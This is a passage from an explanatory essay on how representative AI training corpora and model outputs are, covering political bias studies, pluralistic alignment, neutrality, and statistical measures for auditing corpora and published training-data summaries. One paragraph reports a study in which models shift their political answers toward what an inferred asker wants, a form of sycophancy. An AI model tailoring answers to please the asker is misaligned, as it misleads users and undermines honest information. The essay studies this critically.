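The model's responses were also far more concentrated on one answer than any population's. Given a choice between a good democracy and a strong economy, it gave the economy a probability of 1.35%. In surveys, 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose the economy.

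Much of this certainty probably comes from post-training. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) compared models before and after post-training, using a distance that is 0 when a model's answers are spread across the options exactly as a population's are. For one version of Meta's Llama 2, the distance from American answers rose from 0.37 to 0.53, and the distance rose in almost every other comparison too. Pretraining rewards a model for matching the probabilities in the text, while post-training usually rewards it for the answers that raters like best.

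These models are now old, but recent ones still lean left on most tests. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) looked at which arguments eight models raised, which they raised first and which they developed most in open-ended answers. It placed all eight on the libertarian left, though to varying degrees. On economic questions, Grok 4 opened with a left-wing argument 52% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-4o. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found the same tendency in larger models, but warns that this doesn't prove that every model has a stable ideology.

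Two other studies give reasons to take that warning seriously. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models a questionnaire that Swiss politicians fill in before elections, and the models' answers were generally closest to those of parties on the left. Barmettler then gave leading models the official summaries of 48 referendums and asked them to vote. Most of these models voted most like parties of the centre and centre-right, and a model's position on the questionnaire did not predict how it voted. Grok voted no on 45 of the 48 proposals, both progressive and conservative, which looks more like an aversion to change than an ideology. GPT-5.4 matched the voters' decision in 98% of referendums, though its training data may have included some of the results.

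Models' answers depend even more on who is asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, asked six models 500 questions that divide American voters. With no information about the asker, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70 to 77% of the questions. This fell to between 14 and 43% when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, but rose only to between 85 and 93% when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat. When asked which answer an unidentified asker wanted, the models chose the Democrats' answer 75% of the time, and they usually took the asker for a researcher or pollster.

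A left-leaning score therefore partly reflects a model's prediction about who writes questionnaires. Users who give no political cues will still often get left-leaning answers. But nobody can infer the make-up of the corpus from such a score, because post-training, the choice of test and the apparent identity of the asker all affect the score.

### The average and the groups behind it

Some developers try to make a model represent a particular country by training it further on that country's survey answers. *Population Fidelity* (da Silva, Lukk and colleagues, September 2026) tests whether this works. It starts from the observation that a model can match a population's average and still be wrong about everyone in it.

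An invented example shows how. Suppose a survey asks who attends religious services every week, and students, workers and pensioners are equally numerous.

| | Students | Workers | Pensioners | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 20% | 30% | 80% | 43% |
| Model 1 | 43% | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| Model 2 | 30% | 80% | 20% | 43% |

Both models have the right average. Model 1 has lost the differences between groups, and Model 2 has given them to the wrong groups.

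To detect such errors, da Silva and colleagues use three scores, each from 0 to 1:

- *Accuracy* is 1 minus the average distance between the model's answers for a group and the group's real answers.
- *Adaptability* compares how far apart the groups typically are in the model and in the survey. If the model's groups are half or twice as far apart as the real ones, the score is 0.5.
- *Structure* is the rank correlation between the two sets of distances. It is high if the groups that resemble each other in the survey also do so in the model, and any negative correlation counts as 0.

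The overall score is

(accuracy × adaptability × structure)<sup>1/3</sup>,

so a model can't make up for failing on one part by doing well on another. Model 1 has an accuracy of 0.76 but an adaptability of 0. Model 2 has an adaptability of 1 but a structure of 0, and an accuracy of only 0.60. Both get an overall score of 0.

The researchers applied this to real answers about happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust from more than 600 groups in five countries, defined by age, sex, education and similar features. Across 164 combinations of model, question and method, the median accuracy was 0.83 and the median structure was 0.06. But giving every group the overall average, as Model 1 does, was at least as accurate as the real model in 157 of the 164 cases.

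They then trained six models further on German or Mexican answers to other survey questions. The Mexican training moved the models' average closer to the Mexican average, by 0.038 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the overall score within Mexico fell slightly, by 0.010. Structure hardly changed, but the models showed smaller differences among Mexicans, with median adaptability dropping from 0.62 to 0.42. The German training didn't improve the overall score either.

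The study covers only four questions, all asked in English, and it changed the models through a small amount of later training rather than a different pretraining corpus. A corpus with far more text by Mexicans of all kinds might do better. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about claims that a model "represents" a country because its answers match the national average. Gini and Galvani's sample of Italian districts had a similar fault. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) adds a test of whether a model's answers to different questions correlate as people's do. For example, a model's answers could match every percentage and still be unrealistic if they showed religious people as no more likely than others to oppose abortion.

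### Three kinds of pluralism

Someone who wants a model to reflect many viewpoints may not want it to imitate a population. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three things a pluralistic model could do, and each requires something different from the corpus.

| Kind | What the model does | Nearest sense of "representative" |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Gives all the reasonable answers in one reply | Coverage |
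| Steerable | Answers from whichever outlook the user asks for | Coverage, with enough text on each outlook to avoid caricature |
| Distributional | Gives each answer as often as a chosen population does | Proportionality |

The name "Overton" comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable. Suppose 70% of a population see nothing wrong with eating meat, 20% think people should eat less of it, and 10% think it is wrong. An Overton-pluralistic model presents all three positions to everyone who asks. A steerable model gives a vegan's answer to a user who wants it. A distributional model gives the first answer to 70% of users, the second to 20%, and the third to 10%.

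That last behaviour would help a researcher who wanted to test a survey on a model before paying for respondents. It would be a bizarre way to give advice, since each person's answer would depend on luck. Sorensen and colleagues also point out that a distributional model repeats harmful opinions as often as people hold them, and that nobody has said which population a general-purpose chatbot should match. They suggest training on more text from the target population as one way to match it more closely. For most uses of a general-purpose model, though, the other two kinds make more sense, and neither needs proportional data.

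Overton pluralism is also difficult to apply, because someone has to decide which answers are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. They intend this for questions without an established correct answer, so someone must also decide which questions are settled. Treating a settled question as open produces false balance. To address this, they propose that the model state how much support or certainty each answer has. Proportions then matter again, but the model reports them as facts, which a good poll can supply, and the corpus doesn't have to match them.

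Post-training may be the better place to teach this behaviour. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a single small model to give several perspectives in one answer. An earlier system needed a group of models for different communities and another model to combine their answers. A model trained in this way can only give views that it has already learned or that its trainers supply.

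### Whether neutrality is possible

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that developers cannot avoid all these choices by aiming for neutrality, because nobody can be neutral. They reason that the midpoint between left and right is itself a political position, that saying nothing favours whichever side is already stronger, and that the ideal of neutrality rests on values, such as tolerance, that some people reject. Neutrality is also technically difficult because people with opinions write the training data and rate the answers.

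John Rawls distinguished several kinds of neutrality. According to *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), he held that neutrality of procedure, of aim and of effect could not all be achieved together, and that neutrality of effect was out of reach because institutions such as schools inevitably influence which views thrive. A quality filter for a corpus, for example, can be neutral in aim but not in effect. The US government's rule against *intentionally* building ideology into a model requires neutrality of aim.

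Fisher and colleagues propose eight ways to approximate neutrality, following the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that it "can be a matter of degree". In a single response, a model can refuse to answer, avoid the question, present all reasonable views, or state a view and label it as partial. A whole system can treat all users alike, adapt to each user's politics, or come with an account of its biases. Many systems with different leanings can also balance one another.

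Each approach has a drawback. Refusing to answer is safe but doesn't help someone who wants to know their rights. Presenting every view can overwhelm the reader and treat weak views as equal to strong ones. In the researchers' tests, one of Anthropic's Claude models gave several sides in 69% of its answers to questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The researchers thought it should simply have answered these questions. A model can't both treat all users alike and adapt to each of them. The models that Törnberg and Schimmel tested come closer to adapting, because they moved right for a conservative and stayed left for a progressive, though nobody seems to have chosen this behavior.

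Fisher and colleagues acknowledge the objection that a limited neutrality may be possible. A developer could justify its choices without claiming that any way of life is better than another, as long as it admits that it relies on values such as tolerance. Another objection is that people may not want neutrality, since many prefer a model that agrees with them, and that companies have a right to publish opinions.

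A more awkward objection is that, if there is no neutral point, it is hard to see what an "approximate" neutrality gets closer to. The best answer is probably that one can find a particular unfairness without finding the midpoint. A model that will write a joke about one party's leader but refuses to write one about the other's treats them differently, wherever the political centre lies. A developer can look for similar unequal treatment in a corpus, for instance by checking whether a filter removes equally well-written articles from left-wing and right-wing magazines at different rates. The impossibility of perfect neutrality therefore doesn't excuse a developer from fixing a measured bias.

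Balancing viewpoints across AI systems would require the least of any single corpus, but that balance doesn't exist yet. Barmettler found that leading models from 19 families agreed with one another on the Swiss questionnaire more than politicians of the same party did (92% compared with 89%), and that a model's country of origin made no difference. However, *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* suggests that Chinese models differ mainly on geopolitics, which a Swiss questionnaire would largely miss. Users would also have to know how the systems differ. Fisher and colleagues propose giving each system a "political nutrition label" with separate entries for economic issues, social issues and likely sources of bias, including the training data. Because a model's answers can shift considerably when the user mentions a political party, the label would need to give results for several kinds of user.

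## Measuring and reporting the claim

A political nutrition label for a model would list measured results, and a claim that a training corpus is representative needs them too. The developer can do most of the measuring, because it has the corpus. The steps are:

1. Write down the sense of "representative", the target population, the unit and the features to compare.
2. Draw a random sample of documents from the finished corpus.
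3. Label each document for the chosen features.
4. Find out how often the labels are wrong, and correct the totals.
5. Compare the corrected shares with a benchmark for the population.
6. Report the result with its uncertainty, and list what nobody could measure.

The developer should finish step 1 before seeing any results, because someone who chooses the features afterwards can get almost any score. *The Global Representativeness Index* (Hadfield and Konya, 2026) compared seven worldwide surveys about AI, each of roughly 1,000 people, with population figures. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the surveys averaged 0.99 for gender, 0.83 for continent, and 0.34 for country, gender and age combined.

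### Sampling the corpus

A developer can draw a random sample of its own corpus because it has a complete list of the documents, whereas no such list exists for all human text. To estimate shares of documents, it gives every document the same chance of selection. To estimate shares of tokens, it makes each document's chance proportional to its length multiplied by the number of times it appears in training. The two kinds of share can differ a lot. If a tenth of the documents are books of 100,000 tokens and the rest are posts of 500, the books hold 96% of the tokens.

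For a language with share q in a sample of n documents, the margin of error is about

1.96 × √(q(1 − q)/n).

If a language makes up 1% of a sample of 1,000 documents, the margin of error is 0.6 percentage points, so its true share could be anywhere from 0.4% to 1.6%. To reduce the margin to a fifth of the share, the developer needs about 9,500 documents for a language at 1% and about 96,000 for one at 0.1%. If a sample of 3,000 documents contains none in a particular language, the developer can say with 95% confidence only that the language's share is below 0.1%, not that the language is absent.

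Few developers will pay people to read 96,000 documents for one small language. They have software label everything instead, which introduces a different error.

### Correcting the labels

Suppose a language makes up 0.1% of a corpus of a million documents. A classifier for that language has a *sensitivity* of 95%, meaning that it flags 95% of the documents in the language, and a *false positive rate* of 1%, meaning that it wrongly flags 1% of the others. It flags 950 of the 1,000 documents in the language, but also 9,990 of the other 999,000. About nine in ten of the 10,940 flagged documents are therefore false positives, and the language's estimated share is 1.1%, eleven times the true share.

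The same classifier's errors would have little effect on the figure for a language that is common in the data. If half the documents were in that language, the measured share would be 48%.

If the developer knows both error rates, it can work backwards. Write r for the reported share, s for the sensitivity and f for the false positive rate. The true share is

(r − f) / (s − f) = (0.01094 − 0.01) / (0.95 − 0.01) = 0.001.

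For a rare language, this correction is sensitive to small errors because it subtracts two nearly equal numbers. If the developer estimated the false positive rate by testing the classifier on 10,000 documents in other languages, the real rate could easily be 0.8% or 1.2%. At 0.8%, the formula gives a share of 0.31%, which is three times too high, and at 1.2% it gives a negative share.

Having people check some of the flagged documents works much better. Suppose readers of the language spend a few hours checking 400 flagged documents, chosen at random, and find that 35 are really in the language. Then 8.75% of the flagged documents are correct, and 8.75% of the 1.094% flagged is 0.096%. Dividing by the sensitivity, to allow for documents the classifier missed, gives 0.10%, with a range of roughly 0.07% to 0.13%.

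The classifier's sensitivity is harder to check because the documents it misses are scattered among nearly a million others. Developers usually measure it on clean text such as news or scripture. If the classifier misses half of what people write in chat forums, the corrected figure understates how much of the language the corpus contains, and the uncounted text is the informal kind that corpora tend to lack.

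#### What audits have found

Real corpora have had errors as bad as this invented one. In *Language ID in the Wild* (2020), Isaac Caswell and colleagues trained classifiers for up to 1,629 languages. The classifiers did well on test text, but when people checked the text collected from the web, they found that for many of the smaller languages only about 5% was in the right language.

For the best-known audit, *Quality at a Glance* (2022), Julia Kreutzer and colleagues had people read samples from 205 corpora in five public collections, including mC4. Each corpus covered one language or pair of languages. At least 15 had no usable text, and in many others fewer than half the sentences were acceptable. Some used the wrong language code. The auditors often did not speak the language but could still spot most of the problems, so the developers could have found them with little effort too.

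Some later teams checked their own data before releasing it. The Google researchers who built MADLAD-400, a 2023 collection drawn from Common Crawl, looked at samples from all 498 languages in their first version and dropped 79 of those languages.

Classifiers have improved since these audits, but small languages are still rare on the web, so even with a low false positive rate, most of the text labelled as a small language can be something else. The figure of 300 million Javanese tokens in mC4 counts text that software labelled as Javanese, some of which may not be Javanese. When a developer announces a corpus in 1,000 languages, it is reasonable to ask how many of those languages a person has checked by reading a sample.

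The same arithmetic applies to labels for dialect, viewpoint or AI authorship, but checking them by hand is less reliable. Two readers will nearly always agree that a page is in Javanese but may well disagree about whether it leans left. A developer can have two people label the same documents and report how often they agree, though they could both be wrong even when they agree.

### Measuring proportionality

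The simplest measure of proportionality is the *total variation distance*. If p<sub>g</sub> is group *g*'s share of the population and q<sub>g</sub> is its share of the corpus, the distance is

½ Σ |q<sub>g</sub> − p<sub>g</sub>|.

In the three-language world, the corpus shares are 90, 9 and 1 percent and the speaker shares are 50, 30 and 20 percent, so the distance is

½ × (0.40 + 0.21 + 0.19) = 0.40.

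The distance between the corpus's language shares and the population's is 0.4, so 40% of the corpus would have to change language for the shares to match. The distance is 0 for a perfect match and 1 if the corpus and the population have no groups in common. If the corpus is compared with existing text instead of the population, the distance is 0.

Hadfield and Konya subtract the distance from 1 to get their index. They chose it over the Kullback-Leibler divergence partly because it is easier to explain and because the divergence can become infinite when one of the shares is zero. But the two measures can give very different verdicts. The three-language corpus has a divergence of 0.67 from speakers, which counts as a failure on the scale that Stefani and colleagues suggested for aviation data. On Hadfield and Konya's index it scores 0.60, on the border between "moderate" and "good", although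 language C has a twentieth of its proper share. The verbal grades on both scales are conventions, and a developer would do better to publish the shares.

Grouping matters as much as the choice of measure. If the developer combines A and B into "major languages", that group makes up 99% of the corpus and 80% of speakers, and the distance falls from 0.40 to 0.19 although the data is unchanged. Very fine groups cause the opposite problem, because a small sample can't match them all. In simulations by Hadfield and Konya, the best score 1,000 people could achieve for country, gender and age combined was about 0.79. A developer who estimates the distance from a small sample of documents will likewise find some distance even if the corpus matches perfectly.

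The distance also treats too much and too little as equally bad. Consider another corpus with 10% A, 50% B and 40% C. Its distance from speakers is also 0.40, but it has plenty of text in the two smaller languages. To tell such cases apart, Hadfield and Konya recommend reporting the *design effect* as well, which in this notation is

Σ p<sub>g</sub>² / q<sub>g</sub>.

The design effect measures how much precision a researcher loses by reweighting a sample to match the population. It is about 5.3 for the original corpus, so 1,000 randomly drawn documents, reweighted to match the speakers, give as much precision as about 190 documents that need no reweighting. For the other corpus it is 2.8, and 1,000 documents give as much precision as about 360. C accounts for three quarters of the first figure because its few documents have to represent a fifth of the speakers.

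Measuring representativeness still requires choosing a population. Hadfield and Konya state their choice openly, as "one person, one unit of representativeness", and let users substitute another. They also offer a target that gives each group a share proportional to the square root of its population, which for the three languages would be about 42, 32 and 26 percent. These shares are close to the ones calculated from Rolf and colleagues' error formula, though the reasons behind them are quite different. Benchmarks also go out of date; Hadfield and Konya's figures for religion, for example, are from 2010.

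### Measuring coverage

The obvious measure of coverage is the number of groups that reach a stated minimum. If the minimum rises from 10 billion tokens to 20 billion, the three-language corpus covers two languages instead of three. The count depends on the minimum and the list of groups, so someone has to defend both. It also doesn't distinguish a language just above the minimum from one with a hundred times as much text. Hadfield and Konya's version of coverage requires only one respondent from each group large enough that a proportional sample would be expected to include one. That is a sensible test for a survey, but one document per group is no use for training.

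Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard suggest *entropy*, which needs no threshold:

−Σ q<sub>g</sub> log q<sub>g</sub>.

Entropy is 0 when all the text is in one group and highest when every group has the same share. With natural logarithms, the three-language corpus has an entropy of 0.36, against a maximum of 1.10. Raising *e* to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally large groups that would be just as varied, which is easier to interpret. That number is 1.4 languages for this corpus and would be 2.8 for a corpus that matched each language's share of speakers.

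But entropy doesn't measure how much text a corpus contains. A corpus of three short letters, one in each language, has the highest possible entropy, but a model could learn almost nothing from it. Entropy can also be higher for a corpus that leaves groups out. Suppose a developer wants to cover 100 languages. One corpus is half English, with the rest split equally among the other 99 languages. Another is split equally among 50 languages and omits the other 50. The first has the same entropy as a corpus split equally among about 20 languages, so the second scores higher despite omitting half the languages.

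Higher entropy also doesn't guarantee fairer results. In Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard's census experiment, the sample with the best fairness scores had an entropy of 1.82 for race. The other coverage sample had an entropy of 1.94, and the proportional sample had 1.18.

A developer should therefore report the count, the minimum and the entropy together. If it can publish only one thing, a list of the amount of data in each group is better than any of these three, because readers can then apply their own minimum.

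### Measuring selection

Statisticians at Statistics Netherlands developed a measure for the absence of selective forces. Schouten, Cobben and Bethlehem (2009), in *Indicators for the representativeness of survey response*, call it the R-indicator:

R = 1 − 2S,

where S is the standard deviation of the chances of inclusion across the population. If everyone has the same chance, S is 0 and R is 1. The largest possible S is ½, which occurs when half the population is certain to be included and the other half certain to be left out. R is then 0.

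Researchers wanted an alternative to the response rate because it can be a misleading measure of how representative a survey is. In a 1998 Dutch survey, a second month of interviewing raised the response rate from 47.2% to 59.7%, but it mostly added the same kinds of people who had already responded. Official registers showed that 12.1% of the people selected for the survey received a social allowance, compared with 10.5% of respondents after the first month and 10.4% after the second. Of the people selected, 15.0% had a parent born abroad, compared with 12.9% of respondents after the first month and 12.5% after the second.

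As an example of applying R to a corpus, suppose the three-language developer started with a crawl of 2 trillion tokens and filtered it down to 1 trillion.

| Language | Crawl (billions of tokens) | Corpus (billions of tokens) | Kept | Share of crawl | Share of corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,760 | 900 | 51% | 88% | 90% |
| B | 200 | 90 | 45% | 10% | 9% |
| C | 40 | 10 | 25% | 2% | 1% |

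The standard deviation of the kept rates, weighted by each language's share of the crawl, is 0.04, so R is 0.92. The total variation distance between crawl and corpus is 0.02. Both scores are close to ideal even though the filters removed three quarters of the text in C and about half of the text in A. C is too small to affect either score much, just as a rare dialect barely affects the data defect correlation, so the developer has to publish the kept rates as well.

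R has another weakness that matters for corpora. When the average chance of inclusion is ρ, R can't fall below

1 − 2√(ρ(1 − ρ)).

If a developer keeps 1% of a crawl, R is at least 0.80, even if the developer chose that 1% entirely by political party. Schouten and colleagues point out that a low response rate leaves less room for variation. Dividing S by its largest possible value, √(ρ(1 − ρ)), corrects for this. The result ranges from 0, when selection doesn't depend on the feature, to 1, when it depends only on the feature. For the filtered crawl, it is 0.08.

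#### Why the chances are seldom known

Schouten and colleagues compare each person's chance of answering a survey to a biased coin. A survey provides only one toss of each coin, which isn't enough to tell how biased the coin is, so they say that nobody can ever test whether all the chances are equal. Statisticians can test whether the *average* chance is the same in every group they can identify, such as age groups or regions. They estimate these averages from information they hold about everyone, including the people who did not answer.

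A developer has that information for its own filters if it saved the documents it removed. It can then use survey software such as *weightflow* (2026), which reports R and identifies the variable that contributes most to the unevenness. The developer might learn, for example, that page length affects a page's chance of being kept more than language does. A single document's chance still means little, because most filters give the same answer every time, which makes the chance either 0 or 1.

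The developer lacks this information for earlier stages, so an R-indicator for "the corpus" covers only the filters, with respect to a few features. The developer should label it that way.

### What outsiders can learn about closed models

Most people who want to judge a claim don't have the corpus. For the leading commercial models, their main evidence is the tokenizer and the public summary.

#### Reading the tokenizer

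In *Data Mixture Inference* (2024), Jonathan Hayase and colleagues showed how to estimate the mix of languages in a tokenizer's training data from the tokenizer itself. Most tokenizers are made with byte-pair encoding, which starts with single characters or bytes, finds the pair that most often occurs side by side in a body of text, and merges it into a new token. It repeats this tens of thousands of times. Developers often publish the ordered list of merges so that customers can count tokens.

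The order reveals which pairs were most common. Suppose that "th" makes up 3% of neighbouring pairs in one language and 0.2% in another, while "en" makes up 2% in the first and 4% in the second. If *a* is the first language's share of the text and "th" comes before "en" in the list, then

3a + 0.2(1 − a) ≥ 2a + 4(1 − a),

so *a* is at least 0.79. Every merge adds more inequalities of this kind, and together they narrow the mixture down. Hayase and colleagues recovered the mixtures of tokenizers that they had trained themselves very accurately. They then estimated that 39% of the text behind the tokenizer for OpenAI's GPT-4o was in languages other than English, far more than for earlier OpenAI models.

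This method measures the text that trained the tokenizer, which a developer may have chosen separately from the model's training data. A company might add Hindi at that stage just so that Hindi text takes fewer tokens. The researchers estimated that about 60% of the text behind GPT-3.5's tokenizer was computer code, but the model's own training data may have had a different share. The method also needs sample text for each language, and it doesn't work if the company keeps the list of merges secret.

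#### Reading the public summaries

The summaries that EU law requires could settle such questions, but so far they haven't. Open Future complained in December 2025, in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had released new models with only a few sentences about their data. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin has since searched for summaries and graded them. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) describe the method in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. It scores a summary on 242 points under two headings, transparency and usefulness. By 12 January 2026 they had found five summaries.

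The number of public summaries rose quickly as enforcement approached. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported on 7 August that the lab had found 39 and graded 38. The lab gave most a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. Its complaints included summaries hidden on obscure pages and providers that named Common Crawl without saying which of its archives they had used. It also found that no provider had listed the websites it crawled, although the template calls for them. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* later counted 80 summaries and 46 models without one.

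These grades mostly reflect whether copyright holders and others can use a summary to exercise their rights, so a good grade doesn't mean that the data are representative. For that, the entries about languages are more informative:

- Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, describes a breadth of languages "representative of the internet in general".
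- OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports "strong English coverage" and "substantial representation" of EU and other languages. OpenAI used exactly the same sentence for GPT-5.5, and OpenAI had used it for GPT-5.2 before that.
- Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, states that the sources "deliberately include a diverse range of global languages". It gives seven examples, and puts Korean, with some 80 million speakers, among the lower-volume languages alongside Basque and Breton.

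OpenAI and Anthropic claim coverage. Anthropic's word "deliberately" also rules out an absence of selective forces, at least for languages. Google's phrase could mean that the data include the languages found on the internet, or that they include them in the same shares as the internet does. None of the three gives an amount or a share for any language, so nobody can calculate a distance, a count or an entropy from these statements. A corpus that is 50% English and one that is 95% English could both have "strong English coverage".

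The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), for version 1.5 of Apertus, is much more specific. It gives a total of 17 trillion tokens and 1,782 combinations of language and script, and says that each language's share follows its natural frequency on the web. It also names and links the main datasets, so a reader can test the claim about language shares. There is some reason to doubt that claim, because in the first version, which *Apertus* describes, English had about 60% of the tokens, compared with 41% of Common Crawl's pages. Tokens and pages are different units, and the newer version may have a different mixture. But the claim probably holds only among the languages in FineWeb2, which doesn't include English. In its notes on Apertus, the AI Accountability Lab also asks for something simpler, a list of the EU languages covered.

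Even a full summary would depend on the provider reporting accurately. Maynard points out in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* that nobody audits the answers, and that a provider ticks the same box whether a type of source supplied most of its data or hardly any.

Open Future suspects that the large providers reveal so little about their training data because they all train on essentially the same public text. If so, we would learn a good deal about which languages and people the closed corpora leave out by auditing an open one. We would learn much less about how much of the data each language or group makes up, because each company filters and weights the text in its own way.

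### Rewriting a poor claim

The best-known form for documenting a dataset comes from Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*. They borrowed the idea from electronics, where even a simple component comes with a sheet describing how it behaves. Several of their questions bear directly on representativeness:

- If the dataset is a sample, what is the larger set?
- Is the sample representative of that set, and how did the creators verify this? If it isn't, why not?
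- What was the sampling strategy?
- Which subpopulations does the dataset identify, and how are they distributed?
- What did the creators remove or change, and did they keep the raw data?

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard also want creators to judge the data against their intended purpose and not to make "a general statement of representativity".

Suppose the developer of the filtered three-language corpus had written: "Our training data include a wide range of languages and are representative of the internet." This answers the question about the larger set vaguely and the others not at all. Here is a version that answers them:

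> We built this corpus to train a general-purpose model in A, B and C, by filtering a crawl of 2 trillion tokens. We drew 20,000 documents at random, with probability proportional to length, and readers of all three languages labelled them. By tokens, the corpus is 90% A, 9% B and 1.0% C, with a margin of error of 0.14 percentage points for C. These shares are close to those of the crawl (total variation distance 0.02) but not to the languages' shares of speakers (0.40). Before we began, we set a minimum of 10 billion tokens per language. A and B exceed it, but C has between 8.6 and 11.4 billion, so we cannot say whether it does. Our filters kept 51% of the text in A, 45% in B and 25% in C, and we do not know how much of this difference is due to spam. We did not measure dialect or the writers' age, sex or opinions, and we do not know which pages the crawler missed. We have published the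 filters and a random sample of the documents they kept and removed.

At ten seconds a document, the labelling would take about 56 hours, which is very little work compared with training a model. A developer may have better reasons for keeping the shares secret, since competitors could learn from them. It could still let an auditor check the shares privately and publish the auditor's conclusion.

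Gebru and colleagues caution that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains, and a developer could fill in false numbers as easily as true ones. But an auditor could detect false numbers by drawing 5,000 documents from the corpus with the same sampling method. About 50 should be in C, and finding 150 would show that the claim was false. The original sentence could not be tested this way because it is compatible with any number of documents in C.
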